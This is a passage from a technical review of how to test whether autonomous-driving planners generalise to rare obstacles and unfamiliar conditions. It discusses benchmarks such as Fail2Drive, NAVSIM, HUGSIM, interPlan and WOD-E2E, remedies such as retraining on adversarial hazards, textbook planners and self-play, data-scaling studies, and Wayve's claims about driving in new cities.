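Suppose that Planner X passes 80% of these routes with neither change, 60% with an unfamiliar object, 70% with a familiar object at an unusual angle and 30% with an unfamiliar object at an unusual angle. If the two losses added up, it would pass 50% with both changes. The interaction is the difference between 30% and 50%, or −20 points, so the combination is harder than the separate results suggest.

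Changes in driving conditions can also interact so that two together do less harm than either alone. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested small driving networks in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recorded drives. They varied the type of area, season, weather, time of day and kind of road user, changing up to three of these at once. Switching from countryside to city and switching from day to night each reduced success by about 31% on average, but together they reduced it by 28.6%.

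Their most successful type of network used image features from BLIP-2, a model trained on images and text. One version, trained only on rural roads on dry summer days, succeeded in 100% of runs there, 92.1% at night, 60.6% in the city by day and 84.8% in the city at night. The interaction is

$$84.8-92.1-60.6+100=+32.1$$

Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting makes important features easier to see at night. Another possible reason is that the night scenes came from easier streets, since the simulator depends on what someone recorded. Other combinations were much worse. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together cut average success by 81%.

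The networks controlled the car for only 200 steps at 30 frames per second, less than seven seconds, so these percentages do not carry over to complete planners. The study is still a good reason not to predict the combined effect of two changes from separate tests of each. Testing every combination is impractical, since the five factors already allow 96. For rare obstacles, the obvious changes to combine first are the object, its position and the free space around it.

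Bulat and colleagues' results support this choice. In one series, they placed 14 objects half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 metres of road free. Five learned planners and the rule-based expert passed 12 of the objects without contact in every run. SimLingo also passed one of the other two, a vending machine, in all three runs. In another series, where a vending machine reached about as far into the lane but left much less room, SimLingo hit it in all 36 runs. Testing unfamiliar objects on a wide road can therefore miss failures that appear on a narrow one.

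### Total failures behind a good average

An average success rate of 60% could mean that Planner X passes 60% of routes in every class, or that it passes every route in some classes and none in others. In the second case, it is much more dangerous on a road where one of the classes it always fails is common. A tester should therefore list those classes as well as the average.

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) reports that DiffusionDrive had an average PDMS of 88.1 on NAVSIM but scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes, or 5.4%. It averaged about 93.1 in the rest. In 448 of the zero-scoring scenes, its plan left the drivable area. The other 205 had another cause, such as a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian.

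Sural and Rajkumar then added safety terms to the planner's training and a final step that checks alternative paths against a map. The number of scenes that scored zero fell to 340, and the average rose to 90.3. The average over scenes with a score above zero was 92.9, practically the same as before, so the whole improvement came from fewer total failures. A reader who saw only the 2.2-point rise in the average would be unlikely to realize that total failures had almost halved.

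Sural and Rajkumar call every zero a catastrophic failure, which is too strong when a plan barely crosses the road edge. Counting zeros also misses collisions with traffic cones and other static objects, because these only halve the score. A tester interested in obstacles has to count those collisions separately.

Other summary figures can favour a planner that barely moves the car. Across eight planners, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between Bench2Drive's comfort score and the time the car stood still. A planner that stops for every harmless object could therefore get a very high comfort score.

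### Checks before the verdict

**Solvability.** Each changed route must be solvable. Gerstenecker and colleagues checked this for Fail2Drive by having a rule-based expert drive the routes. If the expert succeeds, the route is solvable, but if it fails, the route may still be solvable. In one of Bulat and colleagues' series, the expert hit a vending machine in all 36 runs although the gap was always at least 2.32 metres wide. A tester should therefore also measure the free space. The objects need to be checked in simulation too. Bulat and colleagues considered 23 objects for another series, and seven of them passed every check on paper but tipped over, rolled away or sank into the road once the simulation started.

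If a planner never detected the bins, it failed at an earlier stage than one that detected them and drove on. The tester should record what the planner detected while there was still time to react. For planners that do not report detections, the tester can remove the bins and see whether the plan changes. An unchanged plan could mean either that the planner missed the bins or that it detected them but did not respond.

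When testers add an unfamiliar obstacle to a recording, they should also insert a familiar one at the same spot with the same renderer. If the planner avoids the familiar obstacle but hits the unfamiliar one, generally poor image quality cannot explain the collision, although the unfamiliar obstacle may have been rendered worse. The test software can also cause failures. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the route points supplied to a planner in Bench2Drive can differ substantially from those the planner received in training.

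**Unseen status.** The developers must disclose which places, objects and scenario scripts they used to train the planner and to choose between its versions. For recorded drives, *S2Planner* advises keeping training and validation scenes from the same driving log apart and publishing the list of scenes. If a planner builds on a network trained on internet images, nobody can rule out that those images included a hay bale, so the tester can call the hay bale new to the driving data but not new to the network.

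The tester applies these checks to all 100 pairs for Planner X, not just those with a bad result. Four pairs are faulty because the obstacle left no way past, and all four are among the 24 that Planner X passed only in the familiar version. In the other 96 pairs, its success rate is 79% in the familiar versions and 63% in the unfamiliar ones, with an exact p-value of 0.0015. Planner X detected the obstacle in time in 15 of the 20 remaining pairs that it passed only in the familiar version. The developers' records show no bins or hay bales in the driving data.

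The developers' claim is therefore too broad. Planner X gets past many unfamiliar obstacles, but its success depends partly on whether an obstacle resembles those in its training drives. Better detection alone would probably not fix this.

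## Checking whether a remedy generalises or only adds another known case

Suppose the developers of Planner X record training drives with bins and hay bales, retrain it, and find that it now steers around both. It may have learned to look for free space, or only to avoid two more kinds of object. To find out which, a tester needs to try it on obstacles that are still missing from the training data.

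### Holding situations out of the retraining

Before the retraining, the tester divides the unfamiliar scenario classes into two groups. The developers train on one group only, and the tester measures success on both groups before and afterwards. Since any further training can change a planner, a second copy of the planner should receive the same amount of further training on ordinary drives. The share of the improvement that carries over is

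$$T=\frac{\Delta_{\text{held out}}-\Delta^{c}_{\text{held out}}}{\Delta_{\text{trained}}-\Delta^{c}_{\text{trained}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in success rate of the retrained planner and $\Delta^{c}$ is the change in the second copy. Say that Planner X's success rises by 30 points with bins and hay bales and by 8 points with sofas and fallen trees, which were held out, while the second copy gains 2 points on each group. Then $T=6/28\approx 0.21$, so about a fifth of the improvement carries over and the rest is specific to bins and hay bales. Swapping the two groups and repeating the experiment guards against a held-out group that happens to be easy.

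The held-out classes should differ from the training classes in whatever way the developers claim no longer matters. Replacing a bin with a sofa tests whether the planner can handle new objects, but not whether it will wait when there is no way past.

The tester also has to check that the remedy has not made ordinary driving worse. A planner that stops for every object would avoid hitting a sofa in the road, but it would also stop for harmless objects beside the lane. The tester should therefore run ordinary closed-loop routes past such objects and measure progress as well as collisions.

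### Generating hazards for one planner

On NeuroNCAP, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive detected most of the vehicles they hit. As a remedy, Seyam and colleagues retrained only the planning head, the last part of the network, on dangerous scenes designed to make that particular planner fail.

Finding such scenes by trial and error would be slow, because the planner needs camera images and rendering one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor. Seyam and colleagues therefore built a substitute that needs no images:

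$$\hat\pi(b)=f_{\text{head}}\big(A_\theta(b)\big)$$

Here $b$ is a list of the true positions of vehicles and lanes, $f_{\text{head}}$ is an exact copy of the planning head, and $A_\theta$ is a small network that converts $b$ into the kind of input the head normally receives. Only $A_\theta$ needs training. The whole substitute is differentiable, so we can calculate how a slight change in another vehicle's steering or acceleration would change the plan.

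The search adjusts one vehicle's movements step by step until that vehicle comes as close as possible to the ego vehicle. It sorts the results by angle of approach and timing to avoid repeatedly finding the same failure. A second search then keeps the attacking vehicle's path fixed and looks for an escape path for the ego vehicle. The researchers discarded the 15% of attacks in which the ego vehicle had no escape path with 4 metres of clearance after a one-second reaction time. For each planner, they rendered 50 of the remaining scenes, mixed them with ordinary drives, and retrained the planner's head on the mixture, using the escape path as the correct answer for the attack scenes.

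On ordinary nuScenes samples, the substitute missed almost half of the real planners' collisions, but it only has to find some failures. Before retraining, SparseDrive collided in 32 of the 50 scenes the substitute produced, and DiffusionDrive collided in 26.

The table shows overall collision rates on NeuroNCAP after retraining with different sets of 50 scenes.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
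|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from small deviations, no hazard | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Manoeuvres generated as in Challenger | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Hazards built for the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Hazards built for this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Both planners improved most with the hazards built for them, but the difference was much larger for DiffusionDrive. It improved by 18.3 points with its own hazards and 6.7 with SparseDrive's, while SparseDrive improved by 15.8 points with its own and 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's. Two planners are too few to say which result is typical.

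Some of the advantage over the scripted scenes comes from the escape paths. When Seyam and colleagues gave the scripted scenes the same kind of escape paths, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. The rate was also 30.8% with hazards built for SparseDrive, so searching for hazards against a different planner helped DiffusionDrive no more than scripting scenes with escape paths.

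### Did the test hazards differ in kind?

Seyam and colleagues did not hold out any type of hazard from training. Every training scene and every NeuroNCAP test contains one dangerous vehicle, and the types of hazard overlap. The streets and the rendering method differ, so the planners did not simply memorise the scenes. However, the main result cannot show whether they would cope with a different kind of hazard.

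Two of the comparisons come close to testing a planner on a type of hazard left out of its training. The scripted scenes contained stationary and oncoming vehicles but no crossing ones. After training on these scenes, SparseDrive's score for crossing vehicles (out of 5) rose by 0.74, compared with 0.22 after the recovery training, which involved no hazard. DiffusionDrive's rose by 0.26, about the same as after the recovery training (0.27). The hazards built for DiffusionDrive included almost no head-on approaches, but training on them raised its score for head-on approaches by 0.64, compared with 0.06 for the recovery training. This is some evidence that training on one type of dangerous vehicle helps with another, though not in every case.

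The study provides very little evidence about rare stationary obstacles. Both planners already avoided the stationary vehicle in most runs before retraining, and none of the scenes contains an unfamiliar object or a pedestrian.

The check on ordinary driving is also limited. On nuScenes, collision rates hardly changed and the average displacement error rose by at most 0.06 metres, but this is an open-loop test, in which unnecessary braking has no consequences. NeuroNCAP would not reveal unnecessary braking either. When the researchers retrained DiffusionDrive on the scripted scenes with full braking as the target in every scene, its collision rate was 33.1%, only 2.3 percentage points higher than with proper escape paths.

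Zhong and colleagues trained SimLingo further and tested it on Fail2Drive, which bans training on the changed scenario classes, so their result is a better test of generalisation. Their planner succeeded more often than the original SimLingo on the changed routes overall, but it still failed most of those with a wall. This suggests that some of the improvement carried over to scenario classes it had not trained on, though unevenly.

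### Replacing the learned planner with a textbook one

If a planner detects an obstacle and drives into it anyway, a different remedy is to keep its detection and replace its planning. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) did this with UniAD in the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM. Look gave UniAD's detections, forecasts and map of the drivable area to sixteen textbook planners, each combining one method for finding a path with one for choosing the movement along it.

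The best combination first runs hybrid A*, a search that builds a path from short arcs the car can drive and checks the car's whole outline against stationary obstacles. An optimiser then chooses steering and acceleration for the next three seconds and compares the car's position at each moment with the positions UniAD predicts for other vehicles. Neither step uses examples of human driving, although Look tuned cost weights and safety margins on 120 nuScenes training scenes.

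HUGSIM scores a planner from 0 to 100 by multiplying an average for safety and comfort by the share of the route completed. The best textbook planner scored 41.8, and UniAD's own planner, including its post-processing, scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's.

| Inserted car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Textbook planner's advantage | Standard error |
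|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 4.2 |
| Driving in the same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 | 8.0 |
| Steering at the ego vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 | 2.8 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner started more slowly, but caution is not the main explanation, since its advantage was 14.6 points in the scenarios where the two drove at similar speeds and only 4.0 where it was much slower. It had no advantage against cars that steer at the ego vehicle, because UniAD's forecasts do not include this manoeuvre.

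This remedy passes much of the held-out test. Look did no tuning on HUGSIM, so every inserted hazard was new to the textbook planner, and its score also rose when there was no hazard. But HUGSIM inserts only cars, which UniAD has learned to detect. A textbook planner can go around a sofa only if the system detects it, and on Fail2Drive several planners did not detect unusual objects.

The hand-written rules also make an assumption about familiar traffic. If UniAD detects a stopped vehicle that is in the middle of the lane and aligned with the lane, the path search does not treat the vehicle as an obstacle, because it may be waiting in a queue. The optimiser must then account for the vehicle.

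The same textbook planner did less well on ordinary scenes from another benchmark, nuPlan. It scored 81.6 when given true object positions and a map, compared with 92.8 for PDM-Closed, the leading rule-based planner. It scored lower partly because paths found by search cut corners through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises and HUGSIM does not. The HUGSIM comparison also covers only one end-to-end model, from 2023. Look lists a score of 44.9 on the same HUGSIM scenarios for WA-JEPA, a newer learned planner.

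### Rules and language models on interPlan

The interPlan benchmark gives planners the true positions of objects, so it shows what rules can do when detection is perfect. It has ten scenarios for each of eight types, and a planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero for that scenario. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* tested planners trained only on ordinary nuPlan drives.

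| Planner | Construction site | Accident | Squeezing past a parked car | Overtaking a parked car | All eight types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 18 | 0 | 74 | 9 | 42 |
| DTPP (learned) | 18 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Llama-7B alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Llama-7B with PDM-Closed | 27 | 20 | 93 | 28 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 with PDM-Closed | 52 | 0 | 25 | 9 | 40 |

PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenes but 42 across the eight scenario types here, and even 42 overstates its ability. Three of the eight types require a lane change, which PDM-Closed cannot make. It never reached the required lane, but still scored 62 on each of these types for driving safely and comfortably. Those three scores account for more than half of its total.

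In the combined planner, a language model such as Llama-7B or GPT-3.5 reads a description of the scene once a second and picks a behaviour, such as overtaking or waiting, and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed works out the path. The combined planner did best at the time, but it scored only 48 with a larger version of Llama, and with GPT-3.5 it did worse than PDM-Closed alone. It often switched between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck. The language models that planned the path themselves scored zero on every scenario type with a stationary obstacle or a pedestrian.

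In 2026 a purely rule-based planner did much better than the combination. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extended PDM-Closed so that it recalculates its possible routes at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones, and relaxes some traffic rules when blocked. This planner, RAD, scored 72. The paper's language-based planner, LAD, scored 40, and the two together scored 74. interPlan was evidently hard for PDM-Closed mostly because the planner could not change lanes, and fixing that did not require a deeper understanding of traffic.

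But rules can also be fitted to known cases. The interPlan benchmark had been public since 2024, and Ghosh and colleagues' changes fix the weaknesses it had exposed. They checked that RAD also does better than PDM-Closed on ordinary scenes, but a full test of the remedy would also need kinds of blockage that interPlan does not contain. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes a way to build further variants with interPlan's configuration tool, without altering the simulator or the scoring.

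Scores from different interPlan papers are hard to compare. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports 38.35 for its learned planner and 24.71 for the earlier Diffusion Planner. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports 57.25 for its own planner and 52.90 for Diffusion Planner, more than twice the score *ExecDiffuser* gives it. The teams may have used different versions of the benchmark or of Diffusion Planner. Each paper supports a claim of improvement over Diffusion Planner, but the two new planners cannot be ranked from these scores.

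The simulated traffic may also favour rule-based planners. In standard nuPlan simulations, other vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with vehicles controlled by a learned model, rule-based planners scored lower and learned planners scored higher. The behaviour of the simulated traffic matters less for squeezing past a parked car than for overtaking one in traffic.

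### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a planner trains in a simulator with rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones, so its training can include crashes, near misses and blocked roads that no expert drive contains. *CaRL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to nuPlan with simple rewards and 500 million training samples. *Look* lists its score on ordinary scenes with reactive traffic as 90.6, compared with 82.8 for Diffusion Planner, which imitates human drivers. Those scenes do not test unfamiliar situations.

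Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested whether such practice can replace recorded drives when a planner moves to a new city. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a planner that has imitated drivers in Boston. It then builds a simulator from the map of Singapore, with typical speed limits and traffic density, and lets copies of the planner control all the vehicles. A vehicle receives 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. To keep the driving human-like, the training maximises

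$$J_{\text{reward}}(\theta)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^0\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

where the second term grows as the new planner $\pi_\theta$ departs from the Boston planner $\pi^0$, and $\lambda$ is 0.08.

The Boston planner reached its goal in 42% of Singapore test scenarios. After practice on the Singapore map, it succeeded in 87% to 94%, depending on which stage of the training the researchers used. Imitating 3,200 recorded Singapore scenarios gave a success rate of only 55%. Most of the improvement from practice came from staying on the road, as the share of runs that failed after leaving it fell from 36.0% to 0.9%.

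Another experiment tested whether the planner had learned to drive anywhere or had just added Singapore to the places it knew. When the planner practised in Boston instead, it improved somewhat in Singapore but remained far behind the version that had practised there. Its learning was therefore largely specific to the city where it practised. It may be even more specific than the test suggests, because the researchers divided each city's scenarios at random, so test scenarios could come from streets whose maps appeared in training.

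TerraZero, the self-play policy trained on several American cities, seems to contradict this, since it drove about as realistically in Singapore without practising there. The variety of road maps could explain the difference, as NOMAD's comparison used only Boston. The studies also differ in what they emphasise, since TerraZero's result concerns realism while the largest differences in NOMAD concern success. Training NOMAD on one, two and three American cities, with the same total amount of practice each time, would test the effect of variety.

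Neither method uses cameras, and NOMAD's practice scenarios do not include deliberately unusual obstacles. Look also lists HUGSIM results for TerraTransfer++, a camera-based planner trained without human demonstrations. Its average score of 54.7 is the highest listed. This is promising but not directly comparable with the other scores, because TerraTransfer++ was tested on a different version of HUGSIM, used the end of the recorded route as its goal, and had been adapted to HUGSIM's rendered images. UniAD's score, for example, varies between 25.7 and 34.5 across versions of HUGSIM.

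### Language-model pretraining

Developers often expect models trained on large amounts of text and images to help in rare situations. That training data probably includes sofas and hay bales, even if the driving data doesn't. Some results support this. Small driving networks did best with image features from such a model in Mallak and Maalouf's tests, and guidance from one doubled the toy car's success rate in Dong's hallway tests. But recognising a sofa helps only if it changes the plan. The evidence from complete planners is weaker.

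Ghosh and colleagues measured how much each part of LAD contributed to its score on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. Adding stationary objects such as barriers and cones to the planner's input raised the score from 59.7 to 68.5. Adding the language model and training it on questions and answers about driving raised it from 68.9 to 70.8, less than a quarter of the gain from adding the objects. The language model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might contribute more.

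Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo repeatedly on Bench2Drive with and without the text it generates before planning. The text improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. The researchers then trained a small network, BLUE, to decide at each moment whether SimLingo should generate text. This raised the success rate to 76%, compared with 67% for standard SimLingo and 70% without any text.

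Fail2Drive provides a held-out test for BLUE, which was trained on about 400 routes from SimLingo's own training set and had not seen the changed scenario classes. BLUE's success rate was 84.0% on familiar routes and 59.0% on changed ones, compared with 79.3% and 55.0% for SimLingo. Better use of language therefore raised success by 4 to 5 points on both types of route, but the relative loss on changed routes was almost the same (29.8% for BLUE and 30.6% for SimLingo). BLUE improved SimLingo's driving in general without making it less dependent on familiar situations.

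This is stronger evidence about generating text while driving than about pretraining, because SimLingo keeps its pretrained weights when text generation is turned off. To measure the effect of pretraining, developers would need to train the same network on the same drives twice, once from pretrained weights and once from scratch, and compare the generalisation gaps.

### What newer planners achieve on Fail2Drive

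Ling and colleagues also list several newer planners:

| Planner | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |

BridgeDrive succeeds on about 75% of the changed routes, which is clear progress from 61.1% for the best planner in the original Fail2Drive comparison. It comes close to the rule-based expert's 97.0% on familiar routes, but is still 20 points behind the expert's 95.3% on changed ones.

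BevAD is the most informative of the four because it was trained on drives from the same route specifications as SimLingo. It uses no language, yet its success rate on the changed routes was 13.7 points higher than SimLingo's. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that planners memorise visual landmarks when given a very detailed picture of their surroundings, so they reduced the planner's input grid from 100 × 100 cells to 25 × 15 by cutting off the sides and merging neighbouring cells. In a basic version of the planner, this raised success on Bench2Drive from 36% to 57%, while the error in an open-loop test hardly changed. With a grid of 20 × 12, success fell back to 41%.

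Bench2Drive's scenario classes are also in the training data, so its result does not show that a coarser grid helps in unfamiliar situations. BevAD's performance drops less than SimLingo's on Fail2Drive, which is consistent with a coarser grid helping, but the two models also differ in their cameras and in how they produce a path. Running the detailed and coarse versions of BevAD on Fail2Drive would show whether the coarser grid helps.

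These scores do not show whether training with more kinds of stationary obstacle helps a planner avoid kinds it has never seen, and that question is still open. Developers could train versions of one planner with 2, 4, 8 and 16 kinds of obstacle, keeping the total number of obstacle encounters the same, and test them all on Fail2Drive's unusual objects. If success with the unseen objects rises steadily with the number of kinds, variety helps the planner generalise. If it stays flat while success with the training objects is high, each added kind only gives the planner another known case.

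## Whether training on far more driving closes the gap

Most of the planners discussed so far are research models trained on public recordings or in CARLA. Companies have far more driving data, so a situation that is rare in a research planner's training may be common in a commercial planner's. A planner trained on thousands of encounters with mattresses, ladders and fallen branches may also have learned what they have in common.

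More real driving could weaken some shortcuts too. In the simulated drives that PlanT learned from, construction sites always required a detour. On real roads, cones often stand beside a car's lane without blocking it. A planner that swerved for every cone would often steer differently from the human driver, and training would correct it.

### How much more driving companies have

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of several public datasets and describes a larger one at the chip maker NVIDIA. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. For comparison, passengers spent over 3.8 million hours in Waymo's robotaxis in 2025, according to the company's *2025 year in review*.

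The last column of the table shows how much rare driving each source would contain if the share were 0.03%, as in the Waymo logs that Xu and colleagues searched. These estimates are rough because the 0.03% is a share of miles and depends on which situations count as rare.

| Source | Hours of driving | Rare driving at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 15 | 16 seconds |
| NAVSIM | 120 | 2 minutes |
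| nuPlan | 1,282 | 23 minutes |
| NVIDIA's dataset | 8,192 | 2.5 hours |
| Li Auto's dataset | about 30,000 | 9 hours |
| Waymo's passenger trips in 2025 | 3.8 million | 1,140 hours |

The Waymo figure shows how much driving a large fleet could record in a year. A training set may be smaller, since a company may store only part of its driving and train on only some of what it stores.

A larger dataset with the same mix of situations contains more distinct encounters with rare ones, though it does not raise the rare frames' share of the training loss. The additional encounters make it harder for a planner to rely on crude rules, because far fewer rules fit fifteen thousand examples of a blocked lane than fit fifteen.

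### Do rare situations improve as fast as the average?

Naumann and colleagues trained a simple end-to-end planner with one front camera on ten datasets, doubling the size each time from 16 to 8,192 hours. They tested it in regions that the training drives had not entered. Their main measure was the distance between the planned position after three seconds and the position that the human driver reached. For lane keeping and lane changes, this error followed the curve

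$$E(x)=E_\infty+\beta x^{c}$$

where $x$ is the number of training hours, $c$ is negative, and $E_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. A slightly different curve fitted turns better. The last column below follows from the fitted curves.

| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error at 8,192 hours | Fall in error since 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.88 m | 42% |
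| Turns | 5.2% | 1.73 m | 41% |
| Lane changes | 3.0% | 1.54 m | 30% |

The planner improved most slowly on lane changes, the rarest of the three maneuvers. But it improved about as fast on turns as on lane keeping, even though turns are also uncommon, so rarity alone does not explain the difference. With a larger image network, the planner needed 78% less data to match the smaller network's final error on lane changes, and 64% less on lane keeping.

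None of this covers the rare situations that matter most here. Lane changes make up 3% of the data, a hundred times the share of all of Waymo's rare situations combined.

The returns also diminish quickly. Naumann and colleagues estimate that cutting the smaller network's overall error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and cutting it by 5% would take 273,000. Their earlier estimates were mostly too optimistic.

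In a simulator, this planner's driving stopped improving beyond 256 hours of training data. With more data, it still left the road about once per kilometre on two highway routes with little traffic. No company could deploy a planner that drives this badly, so the result is a poor guide to commercial systems. But it does show that displacement error can keep falling when driving no longer improves.

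Zheng and colleagues found a similar difference between open-loop and closed-loop results with a more elaborate planner that uses cameras and LiDAR, trained on up to 4 million short recordings. Open-loop displacement error was proportional to $X^{-0.188}$, where $X$ is the number of recordings, so each doubling reduced it by about 12%. In closed loop, the safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. The two tests used different scenes, so the comparison is less certain. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also cites a 2025 study by Baniodeh and others that found closer agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results, so the slowdown may not be general.

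Adding recordings of a specific situation was much more efficient than adding more of everything. Zheng and colleagues kept the training set at 2 million recordings but included 2,569, rather than 643, of a car joining a main road or highway from a side road. The error in this class fell from 0.786 to 0.593, or by 25% (the paper prints 22.8%). If the class had followed the overall trend, the same improvement would have taken about 7 million more recordings of every kind. But someone has to know about a weakness before they can target it with more data, and that data may improve the planner only in that situation.

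### A held-out obstacle class

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues provides the best evidence that more training data closes the gap. They removed two of their 23 scenario classes from training, one in which the car edges around an obstacle at highway speed and one in which it waits to turn. With 50,000 training recordings, the planner's error in both classes was larger than in similar classes it had trained on. As the training set grew to 2 million recordings, the difference shrank rapidly, and for the highway obstacles the error fell below that of the comparison classes.

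Zheng and colleagues suggest that the planner combined two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and edging around obstacles at low speed. This is a form of generalisation that would be impossible for a planner that had only memorised whole scenario layouts.

It is a modest form, though, because the planner had already seen cars pass obstacles. The test was also open-loop, so a plan that hits the obstacle could still have a small error. A harder experiment would remove every scene in which the car passes an obstacle, at any speed, from the training data and then let the planner drive.

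### Waymo's dataset of rare situations

WOD-E2E, a dataset that Xu and colleagues built from Waymo's logs, directly addresses the shortage of rare situations. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with images from eight cameras. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments add up to about 22 hours, and the 2,037 training segments alone add up to about 11.

To find candidates, the researchers wrote rules based on the objects, lanes and predicted movements Waymo's software had already labelled in the logs. The rules flag events such as an animal or a large box in the car's path, or a vehicle with an open door in a narrow lane. For one category, they used the language model Gemini to search the logs for unusual objects. Because the rules rely on labels, they may miss objects that Waymo's software failed to detect, and those could be the hardest for any planner.

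The recorded driver's path is only one of several reasonable responses to a rare event, so Waymo asked trained raters to judge alternatives. The procedure has four steps:

1. Raters watch the segment and mark the moment at which the car has to make a decision.
2. A prediction model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a dozen or fewer.
3. Raters choose three paths, at least one of which must be a good response.
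4. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving.

A planner's score depends on how closely its plan matches one of the three rated paths. For a path with rating $s$, the planner receives

$$s\times 0.1^{\max\{r-1,\;0\}},\qquad r=\max\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

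where $\Delta_{\text{long}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the distances between plan and path along and across the direction of travel, and each $\tau$ is a tolerance. The best match counts, averaged over the positions after three and five seconds, and no plan scores below 4. At 11 m/s or faster, the sideways tolerance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five.

This tolerance is generous for obstacles. If the best path clears a box by half a metre, a plan that runs 0.9 metres closer after three seconds would hit the box and still receive full marks for that position. Because the score cannot fall below 4 points, a plan that drives straight into the box also loses less than it should. The score is therefore good at recognising a sensible type of response but weak at detecting collisions.

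In Xu and colleagues' comparison from late 2025, planners with a published description scored between 7.54 and 7.99 out of 10. Poutine, which uses a language model that interprets images, scored highest. It trained on WOD-E2E and CoVLA, another driving dataset. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra datasets help planners of this type, but their figures are mixed. AutoVLA trained on WOD-E2E, nuPlan and nuScenes and scored 7.56, while HMVLM trained on WOD-E2E alone and scored 7.74. The three planners also differ in their training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data.

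In a controlled comparison on an internal test set of rare situations, fine-tuning Waymo's baseline model on the WOD-E2E training segments raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding cameras raised it by another 0.08 points.

WOD-E2E tests situations that are rare on the road, but a planner trained on its 2,037 training segments has seen other examples from the same eleven categories. Some test cities do not appear in training, but the dataset does not pair each rare scene with a comparable ordinary one, so it cannot measure a generalisation gap. Raters typically mark a moment when the recorded car has begun to react. Planners receive the car's past motion, so the ego status may already contain part of the right answer, as on NAVSIM.

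### Company claims about new cities

Wayve, a British company that develops an end-to-end system, makes the most prominent claim to generalisation. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes drives in 90 cities in 90 days with one model and no retraining. Wayve says the model "doesn't memorise routes" and "understands the world".

The result is narrower than the title suggests. Wayve had no training data from 14% of the 90 cities, or about 13. It had sparse data from partners for another 47%, and its test fleet had already driven in 38%. Wayve's slides list Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as cities without data. Minato is apparently the ward in central Tokyo, and Tokyo is one of the four places where Wayve's own fleet collects data. A system could therefore have been trained on Tokyo's signs, markings and traffic without any data from Minato's streets.

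This tour is good evidence that one model can operate in many places with a safety driver. Wayve reports more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving on the tour, but not the number of interventions, collisions or failed manoeuvres, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model drove as well in the 13 new cities as in London.

The meaning of "zero-shot" has also become looser. In a February 2026 release published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve claims zero-shot driving in more than 500 cities, which it defines as driving "without city-specific fine-tuning". Under that definition, a city can count even if the model was trained on plenty of data from it. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, uses the term for driving a new model of truck without new data.

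An earlier release is more informative because it compares performance before and after local training. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve's model reached a level comparable to its performance in Britain after training on 500 additional hours of American data. Autonomous Vehicle International more cautiously describes the model as approaching that level. Either way, the model evidently drove less well in the United States before it had local data, so the result does not support a claim that it needs no adaptation. Five hundred hours is a small amount, though, which supports the claim that the model adapts quickly.

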